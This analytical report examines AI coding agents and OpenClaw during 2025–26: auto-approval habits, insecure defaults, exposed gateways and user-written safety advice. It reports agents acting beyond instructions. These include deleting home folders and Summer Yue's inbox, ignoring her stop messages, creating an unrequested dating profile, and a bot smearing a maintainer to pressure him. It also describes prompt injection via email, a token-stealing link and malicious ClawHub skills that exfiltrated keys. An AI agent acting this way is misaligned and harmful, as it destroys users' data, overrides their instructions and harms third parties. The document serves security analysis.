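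Some commenters in *Another AI fail* blamed Gupta, pointing out that he could have turned on Gemini CLI's sandbox and its option to revert changes. The sandbox probably wouldn't have saved the files, because Google's container can write to the project folder, where they were. The revert option might have saved them. Other readers recommended saving every change in Git, which records versions of a project, and keeping a copy elsewhere in case the agent deleted Git's records too.

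Claude Code was involved in similar incidents later in the year. Docker recounts that on 21 October a developer, Mike Wolak, reported that the agent had tried to delete everything on his system, starting from the top-level folder. The operating system blocked thousands of deletions in its own folders but did not protect Wolak's files. Some weeks later, another user lost the home folder of a Mac, and the computer had already cleared the space before anyone tried to recover the files.

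The command that emptied the Mac's home folder was "rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/". The first three names are ordinary project folders, but "~/" stands for the user's entire home folder. Walker, in *A quote from Claude*, admitted that the first half looked fine to him and worried that he would miss something like this in a longer script. He resolved to pay full attention and to move his agents into a better sandbox. In *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, a discussion started by the user tamnd, one commenter who never lets an agent delete anything on its own repeated the rule that --dangerously-skip-permissions belongs in a sandbox with no important data.

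A container would have protected the Cursor and Claude Code users if they had kept their personal files outside it. It would not have helped Lemkin, because his agent was supposed to have access to the database, and it probably would not have helped Gupta. The Cursor user and Lemkin recovered their data because a copy survived. Backups would have helped in all of these cases, but the short version of the bargain, "YOLO, but only in a container", leaves them out.

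### More auto-approval and more interruptions

These stories don't show how many people ran agents without approval. The best figures for Claude Code come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

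The obvious interpretation is that people become less cautious when nothing bad happens to them. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so everyone in the auto-approve group had chosen to turn that off. The Decoder concluded from the interruption figures that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Even at the higher rate, about 91% of turns ran without an interruption.

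Anthropic thinks new users check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If that is typical, the agent's better performance justified some of the extra freedom people were giving it.

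But more interruptions don't necessarily mean more vigilance. Users who turn off approval prompts can no longer correct the agent at a prompt, so they have to interrupt it instead. This effect alone seems too small to explain the figures. If it explained the whole rise, and both kinds of session had the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks are another possible cause.

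The people who reached 750 sessions were also unusually heavy users. The auto-approve figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Some of them may have preferred auto-approve from the start, in which case part of the increase would come from cautious people using the tool less rather than from anyone changing their habits.

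Users most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. This looks like competent supervision of the work. Stopping a dangerous command is not among the five most common reasons, and it would be hard to do in time anyway. Unlike a misunderstood task, which a user can still redirect after ten minutes, a deletion noticed after ten seconds may already have destroyed the files.

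Experienced users may well have become better at getting good work out of the agent while also becoming more exposed to rare, irreversible mistakes. Anthropic did not measure whether people with auto-approve had more accidents. It also warns that it may not have been able to observe some safeguards, so the 40% could include many people who worked in a container, or very few.

### Normalization of deviance

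The security researcher Johann Rehberger offered a more worrying account of how such habits form in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. Its title borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people in an organization break a rule, get away with it, and gradually come to treat breaking it as normal. The standard example is the Space Shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen damage to its booster rocket seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven people died.

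Rehberger argues that the AI industry is repeating this mistake by relying more and more on the output of language models, which he considers unreliable and untrusted parts of any system. Willison (2025) recommends the essay in a 10 December post, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes economic harm that makes headlines.

Rehberger's argument about the industry may apply even better to individual users, who have only their own experience to go on. Suppose, for illustration, that one auto-approved session in 10,000 ends in a serious deletion. About 93% of users would reach 750 sessions without one, and most of them would reasonably feel that the danger was exaggerated. Among 100,000 users who each ran 750 sessions, more than 7,000 would have lost files. A forum can correct this impression by collecting the rare cases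 in one place, but only for people who read it before their own accident.

Anthropic's study contains a good reply to Rehberger, though it wasn't written as one. Normalization of deviance is dangerous when the abandoned rule was protecting people, and approving every action may not protect them much. Anthropic argues that requiring such approval would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Walker's reaction to the deleted home folder supports this, since even a careful reader could have approved that command. Someone who has stopped reading the prompts is probably safer turning them off and moving the agent into a virtual machine with nothing valuable inside.

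The reply works for people who replace the prompts with something better. The Cursor user from June had not, and neither had many of the others who wrote to the forums about lost files. Rehberger's description fits them well, because they had turned off the prompts, put off replacing them, and had no reason to reconsider until they lost their files.

Past experience is an even poorer guide to the risk of prompt injection. The deletions of 2025 were accidents, so a long record without one was at least some evidence that accidents were rare. Attackers choose their timing and targets, and may ignore coding agents until enough of them have access to something worth stealing.

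## Winter 2025–26: OpenClaw spreads and its users write the safety advice

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the program now called OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It became Clawdis in December and Clawdbot in early January. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, then changed it to OpenClaw three days later because Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue". The old names help date early warnings, many of which give no version number.

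OpenClaw became famous that same week, just after the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and interest in the two grew together. By 2 March OpenClaw had about 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks on GitHub. AutoGPT had taken a year to reach 161,310 stars. *Multi-User OpenClaw*, from a group at the United Nations University, reports that OpenClaw had 363,000 stars in April. Star counts don't show how many people ran either program.

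Many of the new users wanted an assistant more than an experiment. Freelancers and small businesses used OpenClaw to find sales leads. McEachen & Co.'s *How to Set Up OpenClaw on a Dedicated Mac Mini* is by a self-described "technology-curious operator" who spent a weekend on the setup and was not a security expert. In *How to Harden OpenClaw Security*, the security writer Fernando Lucktemberg describes less careful users with no technical background who installed it because a YouTube video made it look cool, often on their main computer and with the default settings.

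### An agent that is always on

The core of OpenClaw is the gateway, a program that runs continuously on a computer the user controls. The user writes to it from a chat app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord. The gateway checks whether it should accept messages from that sender, then sends the message, the earlier conversation and the agent's notes to a language model. If the model calls a tool, the gateway runs it. The tools include shell commands, file access and a web browser. The answer then arrives in the same chat.

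The agent can also start work without a message from its user. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* gives the example of an agent that checks the inbox every morning and flags anything urgent. An OpenClaw agent may therefore go wrong while its user is asleep, whereas AutoGPT users usually had a terminal open and could at least see the agent go wrong.

OpenClaw keeps its memory in Markdown text files, so the user can read and correct it. A planted instruction saved there can also persist after the conversation that introduced it. The keys for the model, the chat apps and other services are on the same disk, some in plain text unless the user encrypts them. Anyone who can run commands as the agent can probably read them.

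OpenClaw is designed for a single owner. From December, direct chats with the agent shared one conversation by default, which suits a person who writes from both a phone and a laptop. UNU warns that if several people share an installation, one person's history, files and keys become visible to another. Security therefore depended largely on who could message the agent or open its control page.

### What early versions did by default

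Since January 2026, OpenClaw has used dates as version numbers, so 2026.1.8 is the version from 8 January. This table covers an ordinary installation outside a container.

| Setting | Before 2026.1.8 | From 2026.1.29 |
|---|---|---|
| Network access to the gateway | Same machine only | Same machine only |
| Login to the gateway | Could be absent | Token or password required |
| Messages from strangers | Could be accepted if the owner had not listed permitted senders | Owner must approve each new sender |
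| Sandbox | Optional | Optional |

Chat apps were the easiest way for strangers to reach an OpenClaw agent. According to OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026), a bot whose owner had not listed permitted senders "could be open to anyone", especially on Telegram, where strangers can find bots. Because the agent could run commands, a stranger might have been able to use the owner's computer by messaging it. Version 2026.1.8 introduced pairing by default, in which an unknown sender needs a code that the owner approves. This change came almost three weeks before the program became famous, so most users probably never had the old setting.

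A mandatory login took longer. Moltbot's *Changelog* (2026) records that version 2026.1.10 made an access token, in effect a long password, the default during setup. Users could still choose to have no login until version 2026.1.29, when, according to OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026), the project removed that option. The only exception was for people who connected through Tailscale, a service that links a user's own devices in a private network and can verify who is connecting. UNU's page from the spring still states that "OpenClaw has no authentication", which is true only in the sense that it has no separate accounts for different people.

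Sources disagree about the gateway's default network setting. OpenClaw Hub's *Security Checklist*, an unofficial page from early February, said the gateway was open to every network by default. ClawDocs' *Security Hardening*, also unofficial, blames an "old default" of this kind for more than 40,000 exposed installations. The project's own records contradict both. A line dated 9 December in documentation from Clawdbot (2025) has the gateway listening on 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same machine can reach. Five days later, Clawdis' *docs(changelog): add 2.0.0-beta1 entry* (2025) described the gateway as "loopback-only", which means the same thing. The project's security policy, in OpenClaw's *docs*, also gives loopback as the default and warns against putting the web interface on the public internet.

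Containers may explain the disagreement. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 refers to the container itself, so even a browser on the same computer can't reach a gateway that listens only there. OpenClaw's *Networking and storage* explains that the Docker setup script therefore opens the gateway more widely, and *Network exposure* describes a similar default wherever the program detects a container. Both pages describe the software as of September 2026, and the January versions may have differed. TechRadar warns that Docker's network rules also bypass the computer's usual firewall. If the script already worked this way in January, people who followed the standard advice to use a container could have ended up with a more exposed gateway than people who ignored it.

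The code also had a fallback that could open the gateway to every network if it failed to bind to the local address, though that should rarely happen. The December release offered an optional bridge for phones and other devices, which listened on the whole local network, so some people may have confused the bridge with the gateway.

O'Reilly and Steinberger (2026), in *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*, describe how a gateway that listened only locally could still be open to the internet. The gateway trusted connections from its own machine. Some users put a reverse proxy in front of it, a program that accepts visitors from the internet and passes their requests on. Because the proxy ran on the same machine, every visitor appeared to be local, and the gateway could then skip the login and approve the visitor's device automatically.

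Jamieson O'Reilly, the security researcher who had drawn attention to such weaknesses, wrote the repair himself, in code dated 26 January. With his patch, the gateway no longer treated a visitor as local if the request came through a proxy the user had not listed, and it rejected the visitor if there was no login. Clawdbot's *fix* (2026) went into the same release, 2026.1.24-3. It made the security audit report a missing login as critical, even for a local gateway, but users saw this only if they ran the audit. A few days later the login became compulsory, which made the warning unnecessary.

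Sandboxing, however, remained optional. Version 2026.1.8 gave each agent its own container by default, but only for people who had turned sandboxing on, and TechRadar's later guide still tells readers to enable it. By the end of January, the developers had taken over the advice about logins and strangers, but users still relied on one another for advice about isolation.

### A separate computer, separate accounts, no public port

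People were running OpenClaw on separate computers before anyone made it a safety rule. An assistant that works at night needs a machine that stays on, and most laptops don't stay on. The release notes for version 2026.1.9 include thanks to two users, Iamadig for a guide to running OpenClaw on a server rented from Hetzner and pasogott for a guide to automatic installation. Guides to using DigitalOcean's servers and the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, followed in late January.

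In early February security professionals gave users a second reason to run OpenClaw on a separate machine, which was to limit the damage it could do. Vaughn (2026), in *You Want to Try OpenClaw. Here's How to Not Wreck Yourself*, told readers to use a spare machine, a virtual machine or a rented server, and to keep the agent off the laptop with their banking credentials and work email. DefectDojo's *Using OpenClaw Without Getting Hacked* made the same recommendation, so that an agent tricked into deleting everything would only delete a virtual disk. Lucktemberg reports that sales of the Mac mini, a small desktop computer, jumped as people bought them for their agents. Unlike approval prompts, a separate machine required only one decision, at the start, and it made the agent more useful.

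Running the agent on a separate machine protects the files on the main one, but not the user's email if the agent has the password, so the guides also recommended separate accounts. DefectDojo called this the "burner" strategy and extended it to the account that pays for the model, advising users to set a hard spending limit there. AutoGPT users had learned to set limits in 2023, and doing so matters even more with an agent that can run all night. TechRadar also recommended limits, along with a different key for each service.

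Some users also began by restricting what the agent could do. gu-log's *OpenClaw Security Setup Guide (Part 1)* (6 February 2026) summarizes the plan of one such user, Jordan Lyall. His agent could read but not post or send anything. It had one chat channel, Telegram, which only he could use, and it wrote its results to one folder. Lyall called this his first phase. The plan limits early mistakes, but it also assumes that the agent will get more access after a period without trouble, which is the pattern Rehberger warned about with coding agents.

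The last common rule was to keep the gateway off the public internet. Vaughn recommended leaving it on 127.0.0.1 and connecting from elsewhere through an encrypted tunnel or Tailscale. She thought this step alone would prevent most of the attacks researchers had demonstrated.

The advice to rent a server made the "no public port" rule more important. A home router usually blocks unsolicited incoming connections, while a rented server has a public address from the start. TechRadar's comparison rates such servers highest for isolation but lists public exposure as their main risk. A user who rented a separate machine but left a port open to the public might have protected the personal files on their home computer while exposing their email to strangers.

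Keeping a gateway off the internet was not enough either. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), a vulnerability notice from 2 February, describes a flaw in the control page. A malicious link could make the user's browser open the page, connect to an attacker's server and hand over the access token. The attacker could then change the sandbox settings and run commands. This worked even on gateways that only listened locally, because the connection started in the victim's own browser. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw, so the protection was to update, which Vaughn had advised doing before every session.

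Not everyone accepted the advice to run OpenClaw on a separate machine. On 27 February, Nodus Labs (2026) presented a guide to a secure setup on the user's own computer. It mocked servers as the advice of influencers paid by hosting companies, and new Mac minis as the advice of privileged San Francisco developers. A suitable server cost about $4 a month, so cost is a weaker objection to a separate machine than usefulness. People who want help with the files on their laptop get less from an agent that can't access them, and they may prefer a careful local setup to a safe one they soon abandon.

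### One guide and its readers

Lucktemberg's guide shows how much work it took to follow the full safety advice. The guide has three levels, and Lucktemberg says readers who skip the first should not run OpenClaw.

The first level has 14 steps. The reader rents a server, creates an account without administrator rights and sets a firewall to block incoming connections except remote login. They install Tailscale and then OpenClaw, restrict who can read its files, keep the gateway local, limit the agent to certain folders and encrypt the stored keys. They connect only burner accounts, require pairing for new senders and run the security audit. Finally, they check which address the gateway listens on. The second level adds a list of permitted commands, read-only access to services where possible, and regular monitoring. The third adds containers and a filter that lets the agent contact only approved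 websites.

Lucktemberg expected the first level to take three to four hours and the second two more, followed by 30 to 45 minutes of maintenance a month. Someone who stopped at the second level, as he recommended for most people, would spend 11 to 15 hours in the first year. He told people who were still learning Linux to double his estimates. He also offered scripts that did the installation in 10 to 15 minutes. They probably protected more people than the instructions did, if only because few hobbyists have that many hours to spend on setting up firewalls.

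The guide lists things never to connect, including the user's main email, bank, password manager, work accounts and main GitHub account. Lucktemberg's general rule was to connect only accounts the user could afford to lose. This rule is the strongest part of the guide because it still helps after every technical protection has failed, but it also removes much of what attracted people to OpenClaw. For example, an assistant with a new, empty email account can't sort the user's real mail.

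Some of the guide's steps are faulty. It tells readers to keep the gateway local with a setting called "host", while OpenClaw's documentation calls it "bind". If the program ignored the guide's version, the gateway would have stayed local by default, and the final check would have passed even though the setting had no effect. The guide also tells readers to open the control page at their Tailscale address, which normally would not work with a gateway that listens only on 127.0.0.1. A frustrated reader might well fix this by opening the gateway to every network. Another command removes the agent's permission to enter its own credentials folder. As with AutoGPT in 2023, users are likely to drop a precaution that stops the program from working.

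Lucktemberg acknowledged that no setting prevents prompt injection and cited a researcher, Matvey Kukuy, who took over an OpenClaw installation in five minutes with one email. He justified his guide as harm reduction, a term from public health for making a risky activity less dangerous when people won't give it up. He compared it to giving gloves to people who were already juggling chainsaws. Warnings had not stopped people from installing OpenClaw, he argued, so it was better for them to run it with some isolation than with none.

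The newsletter writer who published the guide cared enough about security to commission it, but admitted to still working through its steps. The writer had been running three agents every day and was already delegating real work to an agent named Pepper Potts.

Anastasia, who wrote a similar guide, had a sharper argument with a reader who objected that her advice to use a network cable and turn off Wi-Fi didn't make the agent any safer. She replied that it was one layer among several. She was right that turning off Wi-Fi prevents wireless attacks, but the reader had the better point about priorities, since malicious emails and exposed gateways are just as dangerous over a cable. The reader also accused her of playing "a very dangerous game" by advising people to use the program at all.

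Anastasia answered that she was trying to do the opposite by showing how much effort safety required, so that most readers would decide against OpenClaw. But at least one reader, who had wiped a computer to prepare for OpenClaw and then hesitated to install it, wrote that the guide was "giving me the confidence that it's time to just try it". A third reader, Sam, thought users had to choose between a secure agent and a useful one, and Anastasia agreed that every measure in her guide made the agent less convenient.

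A guide like this can raise *N*, the number of installations in the formula for expected incidents, while lowering the risk of each. Suppose it prevents 70% of incidents among people who follow it. For every 100 readers who would have installed OpenClaw anyway, it could then lead about 230 others to install it before the total number of incidents rose. If readers skip so many steps that it prevents only 20%, that number falls to 25. Harm reduction is therefore a good argument for guides that people complete, but a much weaker one for long guides that mostly reassure them.

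jessemeria (2026) responded to the same problem with code. Writing on 26 March, the author complained that most guides skipped the security model entirely, and published nine scripts that set up ten layers of protection. The user could give the folder to Claude Code and tell it to do the installation. This turns advice into something close to a default, but only for people who find those scripts and have good reason to trust them.

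### Shadow's warning

A maintainer known as Shadow had a simpler rule, which was about who should use OpenClaw rather than how they should use it. By 30 January, Shadow had written on Discord that for anyone who couldn't understand how to run a command line, OpenClaw was "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely".

Others also discouraged less technical users. Vaughn wrote for people who could set up a virtual machine and advised anyone nervous about doing so to wait six months. Lucktemberg told readers to reconsider if they were constantly looking up terms. According to Vaughn, Steinberger himself had said openly that the program wasn't ready for non-technical users.

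The advice was reasonable, because a user who can't read a command can't judge whether to approve it. But there is no sign that it slowed adoption. It appeared on a chat server that people mostly join once they are already interested, while many newcomers found OpenClaw through videos and Moltbook. Nobody could enforce it either, since anybody could download the program. In March, Chinese authorities restricted state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks from using OpenClaw. That rule was easier to enforce, because an employer can control what runs on office computers.

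People could also easily pass the test without the knowledge it was meant to measure. A beginner could install OpenClaw by copying a couple of lines from a web page and then answering a setup program's plain-language questions. The project kept making installation easier. Version 2026.1.29 added a guide to installing OpenClaw on a hosting service with one click, along with a stronger security warning in the setup, where every new user would see it. The next versions included a friendlier setup message for Windows. Volunteers who want a popular program to work for more people will make such changes regardless of what a maintainer writes on Discord.

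Hosting companies had a commercial reason to welcome beginners, and this had some benefits for safety. TechRadar notes that Hostinger's ready-made version turns on the gateway's login automatically and that DigitalOcean's prevents two common mistakes. A beginner who used one of these may have been safer than a confident amateur who set up a server from a partly remembered tutorial.

Skill with a command line doesn't guarantee good judgment about networks either. Most beginners can't set up a reverse proxy, but doing so was one way users left their gateways open to strangers. Shadow's rule would have admitted those users. It may still have kept some people away, but the numbers don't include anyone who read it and closed the page.

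### Counting exposed gateways

Estimates of how many gateways were reachable from the internet range from about 900, in Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide*, to 135,000. At least one of the other estimates, and probably two, came from Shodan, a search engine that contacts addresses across the internet and records the responses. OpenClaw Hub gave 1,987 in early February, and the security company SecurityScorecard reported more than 28,000 that month.

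*How to secure OpenClaw on a Mac Mini* attributes a count of 42,665 to the researcher Maor Dayan. *OpenClaw Security* (mrprompts, 2026) dates what is evidently the same count to January. TechRadar reports that the malicious-link flaw affected 17,500 installations. UNU gives a figure of 135,000.

| Count | Date | Method, as reported | What it says about logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 900 | Around late January 2026 | Gateways found through the name "Clawdbot Control" | Many had none |
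| 42,665 | January 2026 | One Shodan scan | 93.4% had a way around the login, perhaps only among those tested |
| 1,987 | Early February 2026 | Apparently Shodan | No figure |
| Over 28,000 | February 2026 | Not given | No figure |
| Over 17,500 | Early 2026 | Reachable and affected by one flaw | No figure |
| 135,000 | Early 2026 | Not given | No figure |

These numbers do not form a trend. If the dates are right, the count fell by 95% between January and early February, while the program was spreading fast. The searches must have matched different things. Shodan finds a program by matching text in its response, and OpenClaw changed its name twice in one week, so a search for "Clawdbot Control" would have missed any control page with a newer name. Scans can also count one installation several times if its address changes, or include machines that have since gone offline. Even with the same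 search, a single scan would give a very different result from a running total over several weeks.

Some figures changed as people repeated them. Xcitium reports more than 900 gateways, many without a login, while TechRadar reports nearly a thousand installations with no login at all. The 93.4% figure is even less certain. *How to secure OpenClaw on a Mac Mini* applies it to all 42,665 installations, which would mean an attacker could enter nearly 40,000 of them. According to mrprompts, it covers only the installations that the researcher tested directly. The number of vulnerable computers can't be calculated from the percentage without the size of that sample.

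Nobody knows the total number of installations either. If there were 100,000 at the time, Dayan's count would mean that 43% were exposed, which would suggest that the advice about public ports had largely failed. If there were a million, about 4% would have been exposed, which would suggest that most people had followed the advice or left the default alone. The scans also can't show why a gateway was reachable. Its owner may have opened it on purpose, copied unsafe instructions or used a container without knowing what the setup script did.

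A scan shows that something responds at an address, but not that the gateway there has been compromised. A visitor may still face a login, which every up-to-date gateway required after 29 January. Even where the login is missing or faulty, the scan doesn't show whether anyone got in or took anything. Lucktemberg writes that within 48 hours of OpenClaw's sudden popularity, researchers had documented open control pages that leaked keys and private conversations. Those cases prove that the danger was real, but they don't show how many of the 42,665 exposed gateways were compromised.

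The counts miss other victims. Kukuy's attack needed only an email that the agent would read, and the malicious link worked on gateways that no scanner could detect. An owner who had followed the advice about public ports would not appear in the counts but could still have had every key on the machine stolen.

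## February to June 2026: incidents, malicious add-ons and what changed after them

Users learned how a running agent might go wrong largely from stories, since scans that counted exposed gateways couldn't show them this. Someone described a mishap in public, others argued about the cause, and sometimes a new rule or software change followed within days.

### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, the social network for agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Three days later the technology news site 404 Media reported that its database was unsecured and that anyone could take control of any agent on the site. Moltbook went offline to fix the flaw and reset every agent's access key. In early February, researchers at the security company Wiz reported that a key in the site's public code had let them read and change its live data, which included 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and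 private messages between agents. Moltbook fixed this within hours of hearing from them. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had posted that he "didn't write one line of code" for the site and had directed an AI assistant to build it.

The usual precautions could not protect this data because it was on Moltbook's servers, not users' computers, though signing up with a separate email address limited what a person could lose. The flaw also put users' computers at some risk. According to Schlicht, agents checked the site about every 30 minutes, so an attacker who could change posts could have exposed a great many of them to a prompt injection. Running an agent in a container would have limited the damage. As with the exposed gateways, the reports established what an attacker could have done, but not how many agents, if any, were taken over.

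The database also showed that the 1.5 million agents belonged to only 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. Anyone who had judged OpenClaw's popularity by the number of agents on Moltbook had greatly overestimated it.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, first called Moltbook one of the most incredible things he had seen, but later called it "a dumpster fire" and warned people not to run the software on their computers. His warning probably reached far more people than Shadow's message on Discord, but it doesn't seem to have stopped the site's growth. By June, Moltbook claimed almost 2.9 million registered agents, though it had verified the owners of only about 207,000.

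### Actions nobody had asked for

Another OpenClaw agent made a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site for agents and their owners, although its owner had not asked for one. A container would not have prevented this, because agents routinely open accounts on websites. A list of forbidden commands would not have prevented it either, because few people would think to forbid making a dating profile. A permission prompt might well have worked, since people know whether they want a dating profile, even if most can't judge a long shell command. The case doesn't seem to have led to any change in OpenClaw's code.

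In February an OpenClaw bot publicly attacked the reputation of an open-source maintainer, apparently to pressure him into accepting its code. Willison asked anyone running a similar agent to "please don't let it do this". His request is closer to a social norm in Bicchieri's sense than most of the advice about agents, because it protects other people and not just the person who follows it. But nobody could hold the bot's owner to it, because the owner was unknown and may not have been paying attention. The maintainer invited the owner to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred, so they could work out together what had happened.

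Some readers on the forum Hacker News doubted that the bot had acted on its own. Willison thought it could have, but pointed out that its owner could easily have told it to. If the bot chose the attack itself, the lesson is that owners need to supervise their agents more closely, but if the owner ordered it, safety advice for owners would have made no difference.

### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known accident of the period happened to Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had been testing OpenClaw on a small "toy inbox", where it worked well, and in late February she let it look at her real one. In posts quoted by Willison on 23 February, she said she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to."

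A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and by her account the agent lost her instruction in the process. The agent then began deleting her mail. In her screenshot of the chat, a comment in one of the agent's commands describes a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep.

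At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". Running the agent on a separate computer didn't protect her email and made the agent harder to stop.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports a loss of hundreds of emails. If the agent only moved them to the trash, as its comment suggests, she could probably have restored many of them.

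Yue's instruction had the same weakness as the freeze Jason Lemkin ordered at Replit in 2025: it existed only as text in the conversation. Compaction can't remove a permission prompt, because the prompt is part of the program. But OpenClaw ran commands on the host without prompts by default, and Yue was using her instruction as a substitute. Even a permission prompt would have protected her only if she had read it carefully, because a single approved command could have looped through the whole inbox. Read-only access to the mailbox would have been safer, and the agent could still have made suggestions, which was all she wanted from it.

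Losing the instruction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after Yue sent three new messages telling it to stop. It probably handled ordinary messages only after finishing what it was doing. OpenClaw had special stop phrases for this reason, but Yue's messages evidently didn't match them.

The software changed within about two days. In a test version numbered for 24 February, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that stop a running agent. It also made the phrases work with punctuation at the end, as in the release notes' example, "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" The notes don't mention Yue, but two of the new phrases match her messages so closely that coincidence is unlikely. Her other message, "Stop don't do anything", probably still would not have worked, because the whole message still had to match a known phrase.

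This was a good fix for part of the problem. Users in a panic had needed to remember the right words, but the update added the words one user had typed in a panic, and these worked for everyone who installed it. Compaction could still remove an instruction, however, and the new phrases help only people who are watching when that happens.

The community's Openclaw Newsletter carried Yue's story and the new stop phrases in the same issue. Samer drew broader lessons in *Meta AI Safety Director's OpenClaw Agent Deletes Her Entire Inbox on Camera*, recommending "hard approval gates", a way to shut the agent down remotely, and never relying on instructions in the prompt alone, all of which would have helped Yue.

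The facts changed as people retold the story. Samer writes that Yue was demonstrating the agent on a live stream, which her own account doesn't mention, and that it deleted everything. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says the agent "attempted to delete" her emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says it ignored a safety rule she had set. The last difference matters most for learning from the case. If an agent ignores a rule, the user might try stating it more firmly or switching to a more obedient model. If the rule has dropped out of the conversation, neither will help, and something outside the model has to enforce it.

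### Malicious skills on ClawHub

By the time Yue's agent made its mistake, attackers were already targeting OpenClaw users through ClawHub, an open, lightly moderated marketplace for sharing skills. Secure Blink, a security company, dates the first wave of at least 14 malicious skills to 27–29 January, as OpenClaw was becoming famous. By 1 February there were more than 230 malicious packages across ClawHub and GitHub.

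The security researcher Oren Yomtov audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with help from his OpenClaw bot, Alex. His company's report, Koi (2026), is written in the bot's voice, but Yomtov checked every finding himself. He found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, independently reported hundreds of malicious skills on 2 February in *From Automation to Infection* (2026).

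The ClawHavoc skills looked like useful tools with professional documentation. There were 111 for cryptocurrency, 57 for YouTube and 28 advertised as software updaters. Another 29 had names similar to ClawHub's, to catch people who mistyped it. The documentation listed a "prerequisite" to install first, by downloading a program on Windows or pasting a command into the terminal on a Mac. The Mac version installed Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and files from the desktop.

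This method got around most of the precautions users had been recommending to each other. A person who pastes a command into their own terminal runs it outside the agent's sandbox, with their own permissions. No permission prompt appears, because the agent isn't running the command. A separate computer helped only if the user pasted the command there and not on the laptop where they were reading the instructions. Using separate accounts and keeping cryptocurrency wallets off the machine still limited the loss.

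The other six malicious skills used different methods. Two worked as advertised but contained a hidden line that gave an attacker control of the computer during a normal search. One was presented as a weather tool and sent the skill's author the file containing OpenClaw's keys. Someone who tried these skills and found that they worked would have had no reason to suspect them.

Popularity was a poor guide to safety too. Chang, Narajala and Habler, researchers at Cisco, tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" and found that it was "functionally malware". It instructed the agent to send data to a server controlled by the skill's author without telling or asking the user. Someone had artificially pushed the skill to first place in the marketplace's ranking.

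Users could avoid strangers' skills by writing their own. This is feasible because a skill can be a single text file of instructions, and the agent can help write it. Doing so removes the risk of a malicious author but not of careless mistakes, and it gives up much of the convenience of a marketplace. People who already knew what they wanted a skill to do could follow this advice fairly easily, but it was less useful to newcomers, who often went to ClawHub to find out what was possible.

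### What the percentages measure

Two figures from this period are often repeated, that 12% of skills were malicious and that 26% were vulnerable. They come from different marketplaces and count different problems, though people sometimes use them as if they measured the same thing.

At the start of February, Koi found that 341 of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub, or 12%, were malicious. One campaign had just filled the marketplace with near-identical skills. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700, so the malicious share had fallen to about 8%. Neither percentage is the chance that a user would install a malicious skill, because that depends on which skills people downloaded, and Koi did not count victims.

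The 26% figure comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected skills in December 2025 from two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and analyzed 31,132 of them with an automatic scanner. It found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1%. They used that word broadly, to cover deliberate attacks, careless code and patterns that could enable harm even if nobody intended it. A skill counted as vulnerable even if it only failed to fix the version of a dependency (another piece of software it needs). Only 5.2% of skills had the high-severity patterns that strongly suggested malice.

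On a hand-labeled sample, 86.7% of the scanner's detections were correct, and it found 82.5% of the real problems. If it was equally accurate on the full collection, its false alarms and misses nearly cancel out and the true share would be about 27%, so 26% is a reasonable estimate of what Liu and colleagues set out to measure. Chang and colleagues correctly cited the figure as other people's research on agent skills in general, but *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) later misattributed it to Cisco and used it in a passage about the risks of OpenClaw's own skills.

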